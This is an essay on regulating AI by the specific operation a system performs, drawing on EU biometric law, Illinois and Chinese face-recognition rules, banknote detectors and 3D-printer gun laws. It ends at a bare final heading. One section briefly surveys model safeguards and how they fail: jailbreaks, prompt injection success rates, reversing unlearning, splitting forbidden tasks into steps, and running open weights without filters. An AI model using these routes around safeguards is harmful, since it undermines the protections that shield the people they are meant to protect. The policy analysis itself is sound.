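# Regulating AI by the operation it performs rather than by the model

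## What a rule on AI can attach to

Operation-level regulation of artificial intelligence applies a legal rule to one specific thing an AI system does, such as matching a face to a database, regardless of which model does it or which company built the model. For example, a phone that unlocks for its owner compares the face in front of it with one stored record, while a camera that identifies strangers in a station compares every passing face with a whole database. Both may run the same matching software, but European law treats them differently. *Recital 17* of the EU AI Act (2024), the European Union's main law on AI, defines remote biometric identification "functionally", by the system's purpose and how it makes the comparison, whatever the technology. The definition excludes systems whose sole purpose is to confirm that people are who they claim to be, for instance to unlock a device.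 The stated reason is that such a check probably has a minor impact on fundamental rights, whereas a camera can process the faces of many people who take no active part.

An operation here is one specific thing an AI system does, described separately from the model that does it. When each AI product did one job, a rule on the operation and a rule on the product had much the same effect. The two rules have different effects when applied to general models, which can perform many unrelated operations on request.

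### Company, model, setting and operation

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) regulates companies, and places its heaviest duties on a "large frontier developer". This is a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 calculations and that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. It must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. A start-up with revenue below that threshold that trained an equally large model would not have that duty, but would still have to report serious incidents.

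A model rule applies to the model itself, usually based on its compute, the amount of calculation used to train it. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 calculations. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) compares that threshold with the one in a 2023 US executive order, which required reports from developers at 10^26.

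*Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes several state employment rules, including an Illinois law against discriminatory AI in hiring. The Illinois law attaches to the setting in which AI is used. It applies because an employer is choosing staff, whatever software does the sorting. The EU AI Act lists high-risk uses and products, but the EU has postponed the associated duties until December 2027 and August 2028 (ComplexDiscovery, 2026).

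The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) is the newest example of a rule that attaches to an operation. Since 2 December 2026 it has prohibited AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's consent, subject to conditions on intent and safeguards. Its preamble adds that the ban should not prevent providers from developing the technical ability to generate images in general. An image model can therefore stay on the market as long as its provider addresses this one capability.

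Statutes mix these targets. California's bill sets its scope by revenue and compute, but its definition of catastrophic risk includes operations such as expert-level help in creating a biological weapon. The EU AI Act bans an operation, inferring people's emotions, but only in two settings, workplaces and schools.

### The argument over company, model and use

Most of the published debate concerns the other three targets, with "use" as the usual word for a rule on the setting.

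Model rules are attractive largely because they are easy to administer. Only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year, so a compute threshold gives a regulator a short list and leaves everyone else alone, as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues. Compute is a proxy for danger, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes a useful threshold as a compromise between what a regulator cares about and what it can measure. The large developers have added capability thresholds of their own. If tests show that a model can meaningfully help novices create weapons, for example, the developer commits to stronger security and monitoring. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found similar arrangements at a dozen companies.

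Supporters of model rules also doubt that anyone can police uses one at a time. Jeremie Harris told a Canadian parliamentary committee, in testimony on openparliament.ca, that nobody can count the applications of a tool like ChatGPT, and compared regulating each one to a losing game of whac-a-mole. The Center for AI Policy, a campaign group, grants that use-based rules suited the narrow systems of a few years ago but thinks they do not suit general-purpose models. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz goes further. In a passage that Dean Ball quoted in Hyperdimensional's *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation* (2024), Mowshowitz argued that a regulator of uses has to check on everyone's use of everything, which leads naturally to universal surveillance, whereas a rule on the technology is something the laboratory can handle by itself.

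Training compute has become a worse guide to what a model can do. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, give the example of OpenAI's o1, a September 2024 model that improved by reasoning for longer before it answered. The smaller o1-mini beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, yet almost certainly fell below the 10^26-operation threshold that California lawmakers had proposed that year. Compute is also hard to count, because it is unclear whether the total should include the compute that generated synthetic training data or a failed run that the developer restarted. A rule could instead apply directly to models with dangerous properties, but developers would then have a reason not to look for those properties.

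Ball and Ramakrishnan would therefore make the company the trigger for the rules. Their sample text covers any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of broadly capable AI. They contrast banks with drugs. The law can approve a drug once because it stays much the same after it leaves the factory, while a bank's products can turn risky overnight because of something the bank does elsewhere. A company rule can also reach failures outside any model, such as a stolen algorithm or a saboteur on the staff. They concede that the approach is weak if dangerous abilities spread to developers well behind the frontier, a problem for which they have no "very good answer".

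Both investors and academics have argued for regulating how AI is used. Perault (2025), in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, writes for a16z, a venture capital firm with an interest in AI start-ups. Perault compares AI to a hammer: the law punishes the person who hits someone with it and does not dictate how to make hammers. Congress likewise left the internet's basic protocols alone while courts held their users to account. Perault adds that compliance rules on development fall hardest on small firms, which cannot assign dozens of lawyers to them. IEEE Spectrum made a similar case in a February 2026 article, *Don't Regulate AI Models. Regulate AI Use*. Wang, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation*, reach a similar conclusion for a different reason. One model can write children's stories, draft contracts and debug code. These uses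 raise separate concerns about age-appropriate content, client confidentiality and security flaws, and share only the model's technical properties. A rule covering all of them therefore ends up broad and shallow.

Rules on use can be too broad, however. Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss a Texas bill, HB 1709, that would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI with a material effect on access to jobs or services. The bill defined a decision so broadly that a small firm posting a vacancy on social media might have needed both documents, because the platform's algorithm determines who sees the post. A rule on use can also become a rule on the model. Truth on the Market's *Regulating the Tool or the Trouble?* found that roughly three-quarters of the state bills it examined target uses, but it warns that a fraud statute that makes developers liable for what their customers do will force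 those developers to redesign the model.

The company rule looks like the best of these options for unfamiliar dangers that may arise while a company is still training its newest system, but it was never meant to cover other dangers. Ball and Ramakrishnan expressly exclude narrow systems such as facial recognition, and a revenue threshold does little for a person whose face a camera has matched against a database. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) treats rules on frontier models as a complement to rules on use, which seems right, but leaves open how finely lawmakers should divide "use".

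### An operation is narrower than a use

A use of AI is defined by the human activity around the system. Hiring is one example, and it includes writing the advertisement, reading applications, ranking candidates, scheduling interviews and perhaps judging from a video whether an applicant seems nervous. That last task relies on inferring emotion from a face, which is an operation because it is defined by the system's input and output. The same operation can occur in a classroom, a clinic or a car that monitors the driver for drowsiness.

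The difference matters in practice because a rule can forbid an employer one operation and let it keep the rest of the software. Regulating by operation also produces odd results. In May 2024 an OpenAI researcher demonstrating GPT-4o, a general model, pointed a phone camera at his own face and asked the model to guess his emotional state, which it did. Ball asked whether ChatGPT had just become illegal in European schools. He saw no obvious reason to forbid software from reading faces when people lawfully do it all day, and he preferred laws on conduct such as fraud, which apply whatever tool is used.

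On a natural reading of the Act, the answer to Ball's question is no. The Act bans putting a system into service for the specific purpose of inferring emotions at work or in education, and using it for that purpose there. A school may therefore have the assistant but may not use it to infer emotions from its pupils' faces. Ball's deeper objection deserves more weight, since a rule that singles out software needs a reason to treat software differently. Recital 17 gives one for faces in public places, which is that a machine can process many people without their involvement, but that reason will not apply to every operation.

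### Why general models make this hard

When a company sells a face-matching product, a regulator can control that operation by licensing the product, inspecting it or ordering it off the market. A regulator can't isolate an operation this way in a general model, because all the model's abilities share one set of weights, the numerical parameters that training adjusts. The same weights can read a face or correct an essay, depending on the user's request, and they contain no identifiable face-reading or pathogen part that an official could remove.

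Many operations are also dual use, meaning they serve both legitimate and harmful ends. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of coding. Strong coding ability is among the most valuable things a model offers, but attackers can use it against other people's computers. An authority cannot resolve this by testing the model before release. A commentary in Fortune (2026) points out that the tester would have to foresee every context the system might operate in and every tool it might use, including tools that do not yet exist.

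So a rule on one operation inside a general model usually requires someone to interrupt that operation somewhere between the training data and the harm.

### Where an operation can be stopped

Suppose a user asks a general assistant for something that a rule forbids. The developer has already had two chances to prevent it.

Developers can intervene earlier by removing the relevant texts or images from the training data, so that the model never learns the operation. Bengio and colleagues report that this seems to work better against complex abilities, such as helping with weapons, than against simple ones, such as producing offensive text. They also report that training datasets are so large that nobody can be sure of having removed everything. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) adds that much dangerous knowledge is also useful, so the model loses useful knowledge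 too. Developers can instead try to erase an ability after training, which is called unlearning, but researchers have reversed it by training the model further on fewer than 100 examples.

The next safeguard is refusal training. Human raters score the model's answers, and developers train the model towards the answers the raters prefer, including refusals of harmful requests. Developers also write attacks and train the model to resist them. This covers many operations at little extra cost per request, but the model only tends to refuse, and people find prompts, called jailbreaks, that make the safeguards fail. In figures that developers published for models released up to July 2025, attackers with ten attempts at a related trick, prompt injection, still succeeded about half the time, though the rate had been falling.

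When a request arrives, a classifier may check it. A classifier is a smaller automated system that reads requests or outputs and decides whether they belong to a restricted operation. An input classifier can block the request, and an output classifier can cut off the answer. A false positive is a permitted request that the classifier blocks, such as a history teacher's question about a chemical attack. A false negative is a restricted request that it lets through, perhaps because the user has disguised it as fiction. Making a given classifier stricter reduces false negatives but adds false positives. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* rates such filters as very effective at reducing misuse, though they require extra computing and have some exposure to attack. It also describes users who split a forbidden task into harmless-looking steps, which are hard to catch with a check that reads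 one message at a time.

A rule can attach to the person through account checks. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, proposes limiting dangerous capabilities to vetted groups of users and vetted purposes. For a dual-use operation, this may be the only check that can separate legitimate users from malicious ones, since a security engineer and a criminal hacker can type the same request. However, somebody has to verify the engineer, and honest users without credentials lose access.

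In offline monitoring, the developer reviews stored conversations or logs after the model has answered, to find misuse that the real-time checks missed. A reviewer can see a pattern across many sessions and close the account. By then the user already has the output, and developers sometimes ban researchers who were probing the model for safety reasons.

Lastly, a rule can attach to a physical step outside the model. Instructions for a pathogen hurt nobody until someone obtains materials and does the laboratory work, and a forged banknote has to be printed. Rules on suppliers or machines can still apply at that step even if every safeguard on the model has failed. A fake intimate image needs no such step, so preventing operations of that kind depends entirely on the earlier checks.

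The preamble to the 2026 European regulation already names data cleaning, refusal training, content filters, usage restrictions and abuse detection among the measures a provider could take. Developers generally combine several of these, so that one may catch what another missed. Most of them depend on the model running on the developer's own servers. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can download the model and run it without the classifiers, account checks and logs.

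### Three questions for any operation

To regulate an operation, lawmakers must define it so that a developer can tell which requests it covers, preferably by its inputs and outputs. Comparing one face with a database easily meets this requirement, but "manipulating a user" does not, because a persuasive answer and a manipulative one may use exactly the same words.

What a rule can attach to depends partly on what someone can observe. A developer that hosts a model can see the request and the output, but usually not the purpose, and it can't see anything that happens on someone else's machine. A rule that depends on consent or intent therefore needs evidence from outside the conversation.

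A rule's target should be something that can be stopped without stopping much else. Curl and Rozenshtein observe that measures get blunter the further upstream they sit. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) draws the same distinction for hacking. Controls on a model's general functioning are more readily available, but they make the model less useful for everything. Controls on its cyber abilities alone do less collateral harm, but some of them, including classifiers, may need further research before they work well.

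## Biometric law and the line between confirming and finding an identity

Biometric recognition establishes who a person is from measurements of their body or behaviour, such as their face, fingerprints or way of walking. Biometric verification checks a person against one stored record, as a phone lock or passport gate does. Biometric identification searches many records to find out who someone is, as police do with a photograph of an unknown suspect. The EU AI Act barely regulates verification, but it restricts most identification of strangers and bans some of it. An Illinois statute from 2008 and Chinese measures from 2025 cover the same technology but do not depend on that distinction.

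### From a photograph to a match

Verification and identification begin in the same way. Software finds the face in a photograph, straightens and crops it, and passes it to a neural network that turns it into a template, a list of numbers describing the face. Developers train the network so that photographs of the same person give more similar templates than photographs of different people. The software then gives two templates a comparison score, which is higher the more alike they are, and reports a match if the score reaches a threshold. As Grother (2026) explains in *Face Recognition*, a presentation from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the system's owner sets this threshold as a matter of policy. Raising the threshold reduces false matches, in which the system takes two people for one, but increases misses, in which it fails to recognise someone whose record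 it holds.

At a passport gate, the traveller claims an identity by presenting the passport. The gate makes one comparison, between the traveller's face and the photograph stored in the passport's chip. In a search, nobody has claimed an identity, so the software compares the new template with every template in the database and sorts the records by score. An automatic system acts on any record above the threshold. An investigator can instead ask to review a fixed number of records, such as the eight best, whatever their scores. Grother points out that the algorithm returns eight records even if the wanted person is not in the database. Its false-alarm rate is then 100%, and avoiding a false identification depends on the reviewer rejecting all eight.

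### Why larger searches make more mistakes

Let f be the chance that the system wrongly matches two different people in a single comparison, so that 1 − f is the chance that it tells them apart. Now suppose it searches N records, none of which belongs to the person in the photograph. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of getting every one right is (1 − f)^N. The chance of at least one false match is the remainder:

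1 − (1 − f)^N

Apple claims a false match rate of about one in a million for Face ID, the feature that unlocks its phones. With that rate as f, the formula gives the following results.

| Records searched | Chance of at least one false match | Average number of false matches |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% | 0.000001 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.001 |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 0.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 1 |
| 12,000,000 | over 99.99% | 12 |

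The last row uses the size of a mugshot database from NIST's tests. At the same threshold, a matcher that is excellent for unlocking a phone would wrongly match a stranger in most searches of a million records.

The formula depends on the number of comparisons, so checking many people increases false matches just as searching a long list of records does. Suppose the cameras in a station check 100,000 passengers a day against a watchlist of 1,000 people. That makes 100 million comparisons, and at one false match per million comparisons, the system would produce about 100 false matches a day.

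Operators of real search systems therefore raise the threshold. To keep the chance of a false match at 1% across a million records, f, the chance of a false match in a single comparison, has to fall to about one in 100 million. Raising the threshold also makes the system miss more people it should find. In results updated in May 2026, NIST reported on an iris algorithm searching a database of 500,000 people with an image of one eye. The algorithm missed 1.2% of the people it should have found when the threshold allowed a false positive in 1% of searches, and 11.3% when it allowed one in only 0.1%. With images of both eyes, misses rose only from 0.51% to 0.61%.

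Leading face and fingerprint systems also miss very few people. ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) reports that an NEC algorithm had a miss rate of 0.15% in NIST's one-to-many face test. Biometric Update's *Idemia PS hails progress of fingerprint biometrics at scale* gives a miss rate of 0.03% for a fingerprint search of 1.6 million images, with false positives in at most 0.1% of searches.

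Those results depend on good algorithms and suitable images. Grother says that face search will always succeed, but only if the algorithm is recent and among the best, the photograph is reasonably clear and unaltered, and the stored record of the person is not too old. The age of the stored photograph matters a great deal for children. One 2024 algorithm, searching 1.6 million people, missed 15.5% of females and 22.3% of males whose stored photograph was taken ten years earlier, in their early teens.

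The formula also wrongly assumes that all strangers are equally alike. Apple warns that Face ID is more likely to confuse twins, siblings and young children. Grother reports that one algorithm, tested on men aged 20 to 35 at a single worldwide threshold, falsely matched pairs of Eastern European men about once in 24,000 comparisons and pairs of West African men about once in 1,550. A search system with one threshold will therefore falsely match people in some groups far more often than people in others. Police in Michigan arrested Robert Williams, and police in New Jersey arrested Nijeer Parks, after face searches wrongly pointed to them.

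### Three levels of control in the EU AI Act

The Act's definitions, published with its recitals on artificialintelligenceact.eu, make the same distinction between comparison with one record and with many. They add a third term, remote biometric identification, for finding out who people are without their active involvement, typically at a distance. Recital 17 says this term should be "defined functionally", so it covers systems that recognise people by their voice or walk as well as by their face. Under Recital 15, a system that finds out who people are is identifying them even if they consented.

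The Act lists remote identification as high-risk, whether the user is a police force or a shop and whether the place is public or private, but it does not list verification. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, document the system and build in logs and human oversight. For remote identification, two people must also separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although lawmakers can exempt police and border authorities. This rule addresses the problem of false matches, but it may help less than it seems to. Grother judges good algorithms far better than people at comparing unfamiliar faces, especially when the people are tired, untrained or in a hurry.

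The strictest rule is a ban on police use of real-time remote identification in publicly accessible places. It has three exceptions:

- searching for missing people and for victims of certain serious crimes
- preventing an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack
- finding suspects in serious crimes that the Act lists

A court or an independent authority normally has to approve each use in advance. "Real-time" means that capture, comparison and identification happen without significant delay, and under Recital 17, adding a short pause does not avoid the ban. Police may search older footage, but the Act treats such searches as high-risk. They need authorization to look for a particular suspect, but not to initially identify an unknown one from evidence of the crime.

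The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. The European Union's 2026 amendments postponed the duties on high-risk remote identification to 2 December 2027. A system already in service on that date is exempt from these duties until someone significantly changes its design, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private stadium owner could therefore install face-searching cameras in November 2027, leave the design alone and never come under the high-risk duties, though data protection law would still apply.

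### The Commission's own examples

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) apply these definitions to dozens of systems. The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission promised a final version by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026*.

Whether the rule covers a product depends on the operation the product performs. An automated border gate that compares a traveller's face with their passport photograph is out of scope. If the same gate also compares the face with a criminal database, such as one held by Interpol, it counts as a remote identification system.

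Stadiums are a harder case. A system at the entrance that checks each arriving fan against a list of banned people is out of scope, because fans have to step in front of the camera to get in. Cameras on the walls or ceilings are in scope if somebody searches their footage against a biometric database after an incident. Both systems compare strangers with many records. If 50,000 fans pass the entrance camera and the list has 1,000 faces, the software makes 50 million comparisons. It can misidentify people just as a system using wall cameras can, so the line between the two does not follow the risk of error.

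The line between confirming and finding an identity reflects the other harm that the European Commission gives as a reason for the high-risk label, the feeling of being under surveillance. A fan at a turnstile knows about the check and can argue with a steward on the spot, while someone filmed from the ceiling may never learn that a search took place. This seems a fair reason to treat the ceiling cameras more strictly. It's a weaker reason to leave the entrance system off the high-risk list, since a wrongly rejected fan still misses the match.

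A person can be actively involved without agreeing to it. When police photograph an arrested suspect and search a database for the face, the Commission counts the suspect as actively involved, so the system is not remote. A notice alone does not make people actively involved, because they must consciously present themselves to a sensor. Surveillance cameras in a metro station are therefore in scope, but a biometric ticket gate in the same station is not.

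Some of the draft examples are hard to reconcile. The Commission excludes a checkpoint where visitors to a fenced-off public event face a scanner that compares them with a terrorism watchlist. But the traveller at the border gate also faces a scanner, and that system is in scope because it compares the traveller with a criminal database. The difference may be that the visitor knowingly takes part in the search, while the traveller takes part only in the passport check, though the Commission does not say so explicitly. The Commission also excludes a "smart corridor" that photographs people from several angles as they walk into a concert and compares them with a database of registered visitors, because those visitors have chosen to participate. That reason does not apply to unregistered people, whose faces the system also captures and whom security staff then remove.

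Another exclusion depends on what the software measures. If police use video analytics to follow a fleeing suspect from camera to camera by the colour of his clothes and the outline of his body, the system is out of scope because it does not extract or match biometric features. Software that follows him by comparing the footage with his stored gait profile is in scope, although the effect on him is much the same because the police know where he is going either way.

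The distinction still has some merit, because a person can change a jacket but not a face or, easily, a way of walking, and someone can use a biometric record to find the same person again years later. But it is harder to apply to body shape. Recital 15 lists body shape among the features that can identify someone, and the Commission's examples of biometric identifiers include height and frame. A supplier who claims to track only an "outline" will need to show that the software doesn't turn that outline into a template.

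### Illinois regulates collection

The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act does not distinguish between confirming an identity, as a fingerprint reader on an office computer does, and finding one, as a search engine for faces does. Before a private company collects a fingerprint, a voiceprint, an eye scan or a scan of someone's face or hand geometry, it must tell the person in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and obtain a written release. It must also publish a schedule for destroying the data, and it may not sell the data.

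People can sue under the statute without waiting for a regulator, and courts can award $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each intentional or reckless one. Enforcement has been heavy as a result, and much of it concerns verification. In *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2019), the Illinois Supreme Court ruled that a mother did not have to show any further harm to sue an amusement park that took her 14-year-old son's thumbprint for a season pass. In *Cothron v. White Castle* (2023), the same court held that a company breaks the law again with every scan. White Castle, a hamburger chain whose employees used fingerprints to open their pay records, estimated that its damages could exceed $17 billion. Legislators amended the statute in 2024 so that each person can recover only once for repeated scans by the same company.

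The statute has also reached companies that identify people. Facebook paid $650 million to settle a case about software that suggested names for the faces in users' photographs. Clearview AI built a face search engine from billions of images on the web. In 2022 it settled a suit by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and agreed not to sell its database to most private companies in the United States. A law that covered only badly run searches probably wouldn't have led to that settlement, because the ACLU objected to Clearview having the faces at all.

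A collection rule can stop a search before anyone builds the database. The AI Act's classification of search systems is not meant to do this, though the Act separately bans building face databases by untargeted scraping. But Illinois's penalties are poorly proportioned. An employer with a fingerprint reader and no release forms may owe more than a company that searches strangers' faces, because the employer has more employees in Illinois. The Illinois statute also exempts state and local government, so it does not cover the police searches that European lawmakers worried about most.

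### China regulates necessity

China's Cyberspace Administration and Ministry of Public Security issued measures on facial recognition in March 2025 that took effect on 1 June. They cover both verification and identification. An organization must have a specific purpose and sufficient need for using the technology, and must assess the effect on personal information beforehand. Unless a law provides otherwise or the person separately consents, the organization must keep face data on the recognition device and not send it over the internet.

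The measures are stricter than the AI Act on verification. If another method can achieve the same purpose, an organization may not make face recognition the only way for people to prove who they are, and it must offer a reasonable alternative to anyone who refuses. A residential compound, for example, could not require a face scan at the gate if a key card would work. People may not want to hand over their faces even for a check that never goes wrong, and the one-to-one line does not address that complaint. Guo Bing, a law professor, had already taken it to court. He sued a Hangzhou safari park that had switched its season-ticket holders from fingerprints to face scans, and in 2021 an appeal court ordered the park to delete his face and fingerprint data.

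The measures require cameras in public places to be necessary for public security and to carry a prominent sign. They forbid cameras inside hotel rooms, public toilets and changing rooms. "Necessary for public security" is a much looser limit on the police than the European list of exceptions, and officials decide what meets it. The measures do set a strict numerical threshold for registration, requiring any organization that stores the face data of 100,000 people to register with the authorities within 30 working days.

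### What an inspector can check

A rule based on the number of records, like China's, is easy to enforce because that number is a fact about the system. The European rule relies on the same kind of fact, although the number alone does not settle a case. The European Commission excludes an entrance system at a power plant that searches the whole list of authorized people, but includes a search of CCTV footage for one fugitive. An inspector has to establish whether the system compares biometric data, which records it compares them with and whether people must present themselves to a sensor. The inspector can do this from the configuration, which lists the databases the system queries, the search logs and the position of the cameras, without understanding the neural network. The AI Act formally refers to a system's intended purpose, but a connection to a police database is good evidence of that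 purpose, even if the system is marketed for something else.

The Act supports this sort of inspection by requiring remote identification systems to log when each use took place and which reference database they checked. Systems that only verify identities have no such duty, but an operator can turn one into a search system by connecting it to another database. Inspectors would therefore have to examine some of the exempt systems too, and check them again after installation.

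The database also gives a regulator something to act on. Unlike a phone, a face search engine needs a large store of templates with names or web links attached, and an authority can order its deletion. France's data protection authority did so in 2022, when it fined Clearview €20 million and told it to delete the data of people in France. It added €5.2 million the next year because Clearview had not shown that it had complied. When the Dutch authority fined the company €30.5 million in 2024, Clearview replied that it had no place of business in the EU and that the decision was unenforceable. The authorities easily established what Clearview's system did, but they had difficulty acting on a database in another country. A chatbot that recognizes a face from its training may have no separate database for a regulator to find.

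## Banknote detection in copiers and image editors

Colour copiers and image editors can reproduce almost any picture, but many of them block the reproduction of banknotes. This is probably the oldest case of a maker blocking a single operation in a general tool. Central banks put a mark on the money that the copier or editor detects, so it needs no database like the one behind a face search.

### The rings and the watermark

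Since about 1996, many central banks have printed a pattern of five small circles on their notes, repeated at different angles. On some US bills the circles are the zeros in small yellow numbers, and on a former British £20 note they were the heads of musical notes. Some colour copiers stop copying if they detect the pattern on a page. Central banks have said almost nothing publicly about the pattern. Markus Kuhn, a computer scientist at Cambridge, found it in early 2002 while experimenting with a Xerox copier that would not copy banknotes. He named it the EURion constellation, after the euro and Orion. A 1994 patent application suggests that Omron, a Japanese electronics company, designed both the pattern and the method of detecting it.

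The details are still secret, but the geometry makes detection fairly easy. Five points have ten distances between them, and the ratios of those distances stay the same if someone turns or enlarges the page. A copier can look for circles in those proportions without identifying the country that issued the note or anything else on it. Researchers and collectors have found at least two arrangements of the circles, which together cover dozens of currencies. One appears on euros, dollars and yen and the other on Chinese, Indian and South Korean notes, among others.

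By 2000 central banks were also worried about counterfeiting on home computers. The U.S. Department of the Treasury linked a rise in inkjet counterfeiting to cheap, capable scanners and colour printers. In May 2000 the central bank governors of the G10, a group of large economies, authorized work on a system to deter counterfeiting on personal computers. The Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group, which now has 36 members according to its page *About CBCDG*, developed the Counterfeit Deterrence System.

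Currency News reports that this system relies on a digital watermark from Digimarc rather than the rings. A digital watermark is a slight change to the artwork that people hardly notice but software can read. Digimarc is an American company whose agreement with the central banks runs to the end of 2029. Steven Murdoch, a security researcher, showed in 2004 experiments that the detector in image editors does not rely on the rings.

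### A free, secret and voluntary detector

Adobe put the detector into Photoshop CS in October 2003, but the public did not learn of it until January 2004. A spokeswoman for the US Federal Reserve said in Route Fifty's *Federal Reserve fights digital counterfeiters* (2004) that the central banks gave the code to software makers free of charge. She would not say how many companies used it, because of confidentiality agreements. Adobe's spokesman said other software companies had adopted it earlier.

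Adobe received the detector as a compiled module, which it could run but not read. The detector's workings are secret because a forger who knew exactly which features it looked for could remove those features from a scan. The secrecy also prevents customers from finding out how often the detector is wrong, or whether it blocks anything besides money.

The Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group describes adoption of the module as voluntary, but Adobe had little reason to refuse. The module was free, it blocked something few customers wanted to do, and no software company wants a reputation for helping forgers.

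Some artists and designers complained that the detector would interfere with lawful pictures of money, such as illustrations for advertisements. The central banks acknowledge such uses on a website that explains each country's rules on reproducing banknotes. But the detector responds to the watermark and has no information about the user's purpose. Wired reported in January 2004 that users could easily defeat the block. They could also switch to an older version of Photoshop or to an editor without the module.

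Copiers and image editors do refuse banknotes, but there is little public evidence about how much forgery this prevents. In its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group states that the technology prevents counterfeiting and so reduces losses, but it gives no figures. It also says that the overall losses to society are generally limited and that most of the harm falls on the people and shops left holding a worthless note. The effect on forgery would be hard to measure. Central banks tend to add the marks that these machines detect when they redesign a note, usually along with other security features, and nobody counts the people who tried to scan a banknote, saw an error message and gave up.

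### Two state laws on printing guns

In 2026 New York and California passed laws that apply the same idea to 3D printers. California already allowed only licensed manufacturers to print guns. *Some people are making guns with 3D printers* (Lieb, 2026) points out that the new laws are unusual because they target the equipment instead of the person using it. American police sent federal authorities about 1,600 privately made guns recovered in crimes in 2017 and nearly 27,500 in 2023, though nobody knows how many of them were 3D-printed.

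New York's governor signed that state's law on 27 May 2026 as part of the budget, according to LegiScan's *NY S09005* (2026). It will require a printer to check every design with a "firearms blueprint detection algorithm" before printing, and to reject designs for guns or certain gun parts. The definition of a printer also includes machines that cut a shape out of solid material. The New York State Senate's *Firearm prevention technology requirements for three-dimensional printers* (2026) sets out the timetable:

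- a working group of experts convenes within 90 days of the law taking effect
- the group recommends standards within a year
- the state issues rules within another nine months

A ban on selling printers without the technology starts one year after the rules, so it could begin in 2029. If the working group finds that the technology is not feasible, the state does not have to issue rules until the group finds that it is.

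The New York State Senate's *Three-dimensional printers* (2026) also makes an exception for gunsmiths with both state and federal licences. They can buy an unrestricted printer only after the attorney general has verified their licences and authorized the sale in writing.

California's governor signed Assembly Bill 2047 on 26 September, after legislators had weakened it considerably (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs new bills to further prevent gun violence*, 2026). The June version would have banned, from 1 December 2029, sales of printers without blocking technology and made it a crime to disable the technology in order to make guns (California Senate Judiciary Committee, *AB 2047 (Bauer-Kahan)*, 2026). Legislators later replaced the fixed dates with a condition (CalMatters, *AB 2047*, 2026).

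Under the final text, in GovBuddy's *AB 2047* (2026), the sales ban depends on ASTM International, a private organization that writes technical standards. The state's Department of Justice must begin checking by July 2027 whether ASTM has published a standard for blocking technology. If it has, and the standard shows that the technology is feasible, the department has up to two years to write its own requirements, and the ban starts a year after that. If ASTM publishes just before the 1 July 2029 deadline, the ban might not begin until 2032. If it publishes nothing by then, the department can stop checking and the ban never starts. The final text omits the crime of disabling the technology.

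So neither state yet requires any printer to refuse a print job. Fabbaloo's *New York Proposal to Regulate 3D Printers Could Disrupt Manufacturing* mentions an earlier proposal of the same kind in Washington State.

### Can a printer recognize a gun part?

To 3D print an object, a user normally starts with a digital model of it. A program called a slicer cuts the model into horizontal layers and turns them into instructions for the printer. The printer's built-in software, the firmware, carries them out. A detector could run in the slicer, where the whole shape is still available, but the printer would then have to reject instructions from every other slicer. A detector in the firmware would have to work out from the instructions what the finished object will be.

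In either place, the detector can only examine a design's shape. Kerry Stevenson, who writes about 3D printing for the trade publication Fabbaloo, argues in *California Enacts 3D Printing Law With Standards Requirement* (2026) that no reliable detector is possible, because gun parts often have the same geometry as harmless ones. A hand drill looks a bit like a pistol, so if the detector allows drills, gun designers can make their guns look like drills. Rory Mir of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, told Lieb that a detector might block ordinary pipes, or an S-shaped wall hanger that resembles a part that turns a semi-automatic weapon into a machine gun. Mir also worried about privacy if the printer had to send every design to an online service to be checked.

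A printer that screens for guns would compare each design with a library of gun blueprints, whereas a banknote detector looks for one mark. The printer's false matches would therefore add up, as they do in a face search. If, for illustration, each comparison had a one-in-100,000 chance of wrongly matching a harmless object, a printer with 1,000 blueprints would refuse about 1% of harmless jobs. Adding blueprints for new designs would raise that rate unless the printer used a stricter matching threshold, which would miss more altered guns.

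Everytown for Gun Safety, the campaign group that sponsored the California bill, replies that the technology already exists and manufacturers only need to install it. An employee of Physna, which develops shape-search software, told Lieb that such software was "mature" and ready for this job. Physna's assurance is weak evidence because the company could profit from the mandate. Neither claim comes with a published error rate.

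The bill's backers argue more convincingly that the detector need not be perfect. The June version required it to recognize blueprints commonly shared on internet forums, along with modified copies. It also required the state to set acceptable rates of false positives and false negatives, and barred it from demanding that the detector catch every gun. Everytown's examples include a San Jose teenager arrested with 27 finished or nearly finished printed guns. A detector that recognizes popular files might well stop a teenager who downloads one and tries to print it, but it would do much less to stop someone who can redesign the part. Moms Demand Action's *Leading the Way* adds that the final law covers only future sales of consumer printers and aims to keep disruption to lawful users small.

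Stevenson concludes that ASTM will never publish a standard and that California's law is "effectively neutered". The first conclusion seems too confident, because a standard for recognizing known files and close copies looks achievable. But that standard would be modest, and ASTM has no duty to write one. Even the head of the Association of 3D Printing, which supports both states' legislation, told Lieb that "it's not going to work".

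### Why banknotes were easier

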